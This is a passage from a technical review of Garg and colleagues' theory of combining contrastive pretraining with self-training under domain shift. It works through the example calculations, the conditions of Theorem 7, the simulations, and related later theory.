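The first factor is ERM's ratio. The rest measures feature amplification, the increase in the invariant direction's weight relative to the spurious one. In Example 1 it equals 0.833/0.155, or about 5.4. This raises the ratio from 0.11 to 0.60, and target accuracy from 52.2% to about 62%. (One matrix in the appendix misprints two of the entries needed here. The calculation uses the correct ones, which appear in a later lemma.)

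The formula also shows that amplification depends on target noise. A larger σ_sp adds variance unrelated to the label along the spurious direction, and the factor Σ_A⁻¹ gives less weight to high-variance directions. With almost no target noise, amplification in Example 1 would fall from 5.4 to about 1.1. But the noise affects only the target half of the pretraining data. In the source half, the spurious direction still predicts the label perfectly, so a head trained on source labels continues to use it.

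Amplification could also have causes other than target noise. If pretraining used only source inputs, the same calculation would give a ratio of 1.24 and an accuracy of 73%, better than with both domains. Random scaling disturbs large coordinates more than small ones, and in the source the spurious coordinates are about three times as large as the invariant ones. With the other values in Example 1 unchanged, adding target inputs helps CL only if σ_sp is above about 1.5. Example 1 reproduces the ranking of ERM and CL, but not the benefit of target data on the benchmarks, where leaving out the target images lowered CL's average accuracy by about 8 points.

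Garg and colleagues state their accuracy guarantee for CL only for sufficiently large σ_sp, in a series of problems where γ shrinks and d_sp grows as σ_sp increases. The guarantee does not hold at the values in Example 1, where the lower bound would be 92% but the actual accuracy is 62%. It relies on an approximation that ignores the γ² term in the denominator of the ratio above, and in Example 1 that term is 0.142, about ten times the 0.013 that the approximation keeps. The guarantee also does not imply high accuracy in general, because as σ_sp grows in this series, γ/σ_sp approaches zero and even CL's accuracy falls towards 50%, though it stays above ERM's.

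In simulations, contrastive learning did worse with too few features to capture the invariant direction, but extra features did no harm. Pretraining also mapped everything close to zero when Garg and colleagues replaced the strict constraint with a penalty that was too weak.

### Theories in which contrastive features transfer well

The earlier theories that predict that a source-trained head will transfer well treat the data as a graph, in which two augmented images are connected if both could come from the same original. Contrastive learning gives connected images similar features, so transfer depends on which groups of images are most strongly connected.

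Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed in *Connect, Not Collapse* that features can differ greatly between domains and still transfer, because contrastive pretraining can separate domain information from class information. For instance, photographs and sketches may have very different features, but the difference between dogs and cats points in the same direction in both. The theory requires images that differ in both class and domain to have the weakest connections, a condition that Qu and Xie tested on tumour and animal images.

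HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, proved a more general result under different conditions. They assume that all connections between different groups, such as photographs of dogs and photographs of cats, are weak, but that sketches of dogs are connected much more strongly to photographs of dogs than to photographs of cats. Their proof uses a special head computed from the average features of each class and the covariance of all the features.

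Garg and colleagues' model violates the condition in Shen and colleagues' theory that inputs differing only in class must be more connected than inputs differing in both class and domain. In the source, the spurious coordinates are all positive for one class and all negative for the other. Scaling never changes a sign, so the two source classes have no connection. A target input's spurious coordinates can match the signs of the wrong source class by chance, which creates some connection between inputs that differ in both class and domain. The violation is tiny, because the chance that all 20 coordinates match is about one in a million.

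This argument does not apply to the theory of HaoChen and colleagues, which allows two classes in the same domain to have no connection. Their main condition fails for a different reason. It requires every target input to have some connection to the source inputs of its own class, but almost every target input has both positive and negative spurious coordinates, a combination that no augmentation of a source input can produce.

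The counterexample shows that the conditions can fail, but not how often they fail on real images. The gap between source-trained and target-trained heads in the linear probes is more direct evidence of that. A model with no overlap between domains may also be too pessimistic for data such as satellite images from successive years, which probably have much more in common.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on classification error by assuming that overlapping augmentations connect all the images of a class, directly or through other images. In Garg and colleagues' model, a class that included both source and target inputs would have almost no such links between the two. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead describes a shift as a change in each class's average features between pretraining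 and later use. This fits the model more naturally, because the average of each spurious coordinate moves from +1 or −1 in the source to 0 in the target.

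## Mathematical analysis of the combination

Contrastive pretraining gives the classifier two useful features, but a head trained on source labels relies mostly on the less useful one. In the mathematical model, STOC keeps the backbone frozen and self-trains this head on target inputs. Theorem 7, the paper's main result on the combination, gives conditions under which self-training moves the head's weight to the better feature and makes the classifier nearly perfect on the target.

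### Why the head changes features

Garg and colleagues write the two features as φ₁ = c₁w_in + c₃w_sp and φ₂ = c₂w_in + c₄w_sp, so each is a mixture of the invariant and spurious directions. The table shows how strongly each feature indicates the correct class in Example 1. Signal is the feature's average value for inputs with y = +1, and noise is the standard deviation that the spurious coordinates add. (These figures, and the later ones for Example 1, are calculations from the paper's formulas.)

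| Feature | Signal in the source | Signal in the target | Noise in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (mixed) | 2.72 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Second (mostly invariant) | −0.20 | 2.44 | 0.59 |

On the source, the second feature looks almost useless because its invariant part (+2.44) and spurious part (−2.64) nearly cancel. On the target, the spurious part averages zero, and the second feature's signal is about seven times as strong as the first's. This can't be detected from source labels, but it can be detected from unlabelled target inputs, which the second feature separates into two distinct groups around +2.44 and −2.44.

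Let the head put weights h₁ and h₂ on the features. On the target, its score multiplied by the true label is

γ(c₁h₁ + c₂h₂) + σ_sp(c₃h₁ + c₄h₂)z,

where z is again a standard normal variable. Self-training uses the same loss as before, exp(−|score|), so it favours whatever moves scores away from zero. The proof then has three steps:

1. If the signal is strong enough at the start, each update pushes h₂ up, and by at least as much as it pushes h₁.
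2. After rescaling to length 1, h₂ therefore keeps growing until it is larger than h₁.
3. From then on, the invariant parts of the two features add up, while their spurious parts partly cancel because they have opposite signs. The classifier is then at least as accurate as one that uses the second feature alone.

This gives the theorem's bound:

target accuracy of STOC ≥ G(|c₂/c₄| · γ/σ_sp).

When σ_sp is large, |c₂/c₄| is close to (1 + σ_sp²/d_sp)√d_sp/γ, and the bound becomes G(√d_sp/σ_sp + σ_sp/√d_sp). A positive number and its reciprocal add to at least 2, so this version of the bound is at least G(2), or 97.7%.

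### Self-training in Example 1

In Example 1, the second feature has 8.25 times as much weight on the invariant direction as on the spurious one. The bound is therefore G(8.25 × 0.5) = G(4.13), or about 99.998%. The large-σ_sp formula gives a ratio of 9.4 instead and an even higher bound. (The main text gives the bound as about 2, which is impossible for an accuracy, because it leaves out a factor of one half.)

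The update equations also show what happens along the way:

| Head | h₁ | h₂ | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source labels | 0.997 | −0.075 | 62% |
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Equal weights | 0.71 | 0.71 | Almost exactly 100% |
| End of self-training | 0.26 | 0.97 | Above 99.999% |

The source-trained head starts with a small negative weight on the better feature. Removing that weight alone would raise accuracy from 62% to 75%. Self-training moves the head much further, slightly past the most accurate one, because larger scores lower its loss even when every prediction is already correct. This overshoot has almost no effect on accuracy.

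After contrastive pretraining, self-training succeeds from a starting accuracy of 62%, whereas on the raw inputs of Example 1 it needs about 92%. It would fail if it started with the same 62% classifier but adjusted the weights on the raw inputs. Pretraining therefore provides a better starting classifier and also rescales the inputs, so that a small change in the head can produce a large change in the invariant signal.

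At the start, moving weight towards the second feature raises the signal about 4.5 times as much as it lowers the noise. Lowering the noise increases the self-training loss because it brings scores closer to zero, and a unit of noise affects the loss about 3.2 times as much as a unit of signal. The gain in signal is still large enough to reduce the loss overall, so the head moves in the right direction. With the pretrained features, self-training needs a starting accuracy of at least about 58% to succeed, and the contrastive classifier in Example 1 is only slightly above that.

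### The threshold for success

As γ/σ_sp increases, self-training switches abruptly from failure to success, which Garg and colleagues call a phase transition. In their simulations, STOC also switched abruptly, but at a much lower ratio. CL improved gradually, then levelled off because it never completely stopped using the spurious direction.

The update equations give approximate values of γ/σ_sp above which self-training alone and STOC succeed. With σ_sp = 1 and only γ varying from its value in Example 1, the threshold is just under 1 for self-training alone and about 0.2 for STOC. The ratio in Example 1 is 0.5, so STOC succeeds there and self-training alone fails. CL alone does not reach high accuracy there either, which supports the abstract's claim that STOC can succeed where each method alone would fail.

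Outside this range, the combination matters less in the model. If γ/σ_sp is above 1, self-training works without pretraining. If the ratio is very low, pretraining does not improve the head enough for self-training to work, so STOC also fails.

STOC was also less sensitive than CL to how the pretraining was done. In the simulations, CL's accuracy fell when the penalty for correlated features was too strong, but STOC's stayed near 100% because the features still favoured the invariant direction. Both did badly when the penalty was too weak.

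### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 7 covers a narrower set of problems than the simulations. Like the guarantee for CL, it concerns a series of problems in which σ_sp grows while γσ_sp and d_sp/σ_sp² stay constant, where d_sp is the number of spurious coordinates. It holds only once σ_sp is large enough, and it adds an upper limit on d_sp.

These requirements bound σ_sp from both below and above. Within such a series, the limit on d_sp is fixed, but d_sp grows with σ_sp², so it must eventually exceed the limit. The theorem can apply only where σ_sp is large enough for the approximations and d_sp is still below its limit. Garg and colleagues do not calculate how large σ_sp has to be, so the width of this range is unknown.

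Example 1 has 20 spurious coordinates (d_sp = 20), which exceeds the limit on d_sp in both the main text and the appendix. The main text's limit is K₁²K₂^(2/3), where K₁ = γ√d_sp and K₂ = σ_sp/√d_sp, and it comes to about 1.8 for Example 1. The more detailed formula in the appendix includes another factor and allows about 9.6.

Both formulas rely on approximations for large σ_sp, but the exact features don't satisfy the proof's conditions either. The proof requires γ²/σ_sp to be at least 0.38, and in Example 1 it is 0.25. One step also assumes that the source-trained head's weight on the second feature is not negative, but here it is −0.075.

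STOC can still succeed in Example 1, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The simulations and the direct calculation both follow the updates themselves, and both show that self-training succeeds there. However, the main text applies the theorem's bound to Example 1, which the theorem does not justify.

### Why the gain nearly disappears without a shift

In the semi-supervised case, Garg and colleagues draw both labelled and unlabelled examples from the target distribution. The spurious coordinates are then noise in all the data, so nothing makes them a useful direction for pretraining to learn. With Example 1's values, 89% of the variance along the invariant direction survives augmentation, compared with 75% for the spurious coordinates and less for the remaining noise. If the backbone is limited to one feature, it learns the invariant direction exactly.

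A head on that single feature only has to learn which sign belongs to which class, and in this model one labelled example is enough. The classifier is then already correct, so self-training cannot improve it. But under a distribution shift, even unlimited source labels lead the head to rely on the wrong feature, and self-training can correct this.

The appendix extends the argument to backbones with more features by using a general bound on the error of linear classifiers. When some classifier separates the labelled examples by a margin ξ, the main term of the bound is

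4B/(ξ√n),

where n is the number of labels and B limits the length of the inputs. B grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Replacing 25 input coordinates with a few features therefore makes the bound smaller while keeping the margin. Garg and colleagues conclude that a head on contrastive features needs few labels, which leaves little for self-training to add.

This part of the argument is weaker than Theorem 7. It compares upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound for one method does not show that its actual error is smaller, or that self-training could not reduce it further. The bounds are also very loose. With the 100 labels used in the simulation, the bound for the raw inputs in Example 1 is above 100% error. Even for the single invariant feature, it is above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

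In the simulation without a distribution shift, with 50,000 unlabelled and 100 labelled examples, STOC improved on CL only slightly or not at all. This was true even when pretraining had stopped early and CL was still far from perfect, so a ceiling on accuracy cannot fully explain the small gains. With a shift, STOC began to improve substantially on CL once pretraining had passed a certain point.

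The benchmark experiments used source images for SSL, which can contain shortcuts such as the car park beside a stadium, whereas the model removes such shortcuts from SSL altogether. This difference may not matter much, because a shortcut that also works on the test images does no harm, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Networks that are not linear or frozen

The theorems concern linear backbones that stay fixed after pretraining. Garg and colleagues ran further simulations to test what happens when these assumptions fail. They first used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 500 units as the backbone, and still froze it after pretraining. STOC still improved on CL under a shift, and CL was still close to its best without one.

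Self-training alone reached only 51.1% accuracy in the SSL version of this test. The simplified procedure trains only on pseudolabels after its first stage, so the classifier can drift away from the true labels. When training also continued on the labelled examples, as in FixMatch, accuracy rose to 72.6%.

When plain self-training updated the backbone, it reduced target accuracy below CL's, by more than 10% according to the main text and more than 7% according to the appendix. A flexible network can memorise pseudolabels that are confident but wrong, which makes it rely more on spurious features. Garg and colleagues then added three safeguards from FixMatch: the confidence threshold, the separate augmentations and the loss on labelled source examples. They suggest that the threshold makes the network learn first from examples whose pseudolabels depend mainly on the invariant direction.

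With these additions, STOC beat CL by more than 20%. The simulation added them together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The result shows that the theorem's simple form of self-training is a poor guide to networks that update all their weights, as those in the benchmark experiments did, because STOC's success there depends on safeguards that the theorem leaves out.

Similar instability can occur in language models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. As training continued, the method increasingly rewarded agreement on wrong answers, and the model tended to collapse. Taking the pseudolabels from a fixed earlier version of the model made training much more stable, and performance was comparable. The experiment used reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, so it supports only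 the general point that self-training can reward consistency at the expense of correctness.

Updating the backbone also reduces the difference between UDA and SSL. When pretraining had stopped too early, STOC substantially outperformed CL even without a shift, because self-training could improve the features as well as the head. The benefit was negligible when pretraining was complete. Garg and colleagues therefore leave open whether the two methods complement each other in learning features, as opposed to a head.

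### Open questions and later theory

Garg and colleagues name two main limits of their theory. It covers only training the backbone and the head in separate stages, and they leave a rigorous analysis of full fine-tuning to future work. It also assumes that class proportions are equal in source and target, which is often false in practice.

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, a later theoretical paper, addresses parts of the problem. It limits how far each class's average features can move and considers classes absent from pretraining, which the 2023 model does not include. Its guarantees cover how well the pretrained features work later, but not what self-training adds to them.

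*MAST* (2026) follows a sequence of steps closer to STOC's. It pretrains a model on animal sounds by hiding parts of the recordings, then self-trains it for use at other sites and times. Its theory describes how well the pseudolabelled data match the target distribution, calculated as the fraction of sound events that receive pseudolabels multiplied by the fraction of those pseudolabels that are correct. If 80% of events receive pseudolabels and 90% of those pseudolabels are correct, the match is 72%. Self-training therefore narrows the gap between domains as both fractions rise.

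This result applies to a wider range of data than the two-feature model, but it takes the quality of the pseudolabels as given. Theorem 7 shows how pretraining can lead to good pseudolabels, though only for linear features and a very simple kind of shift.
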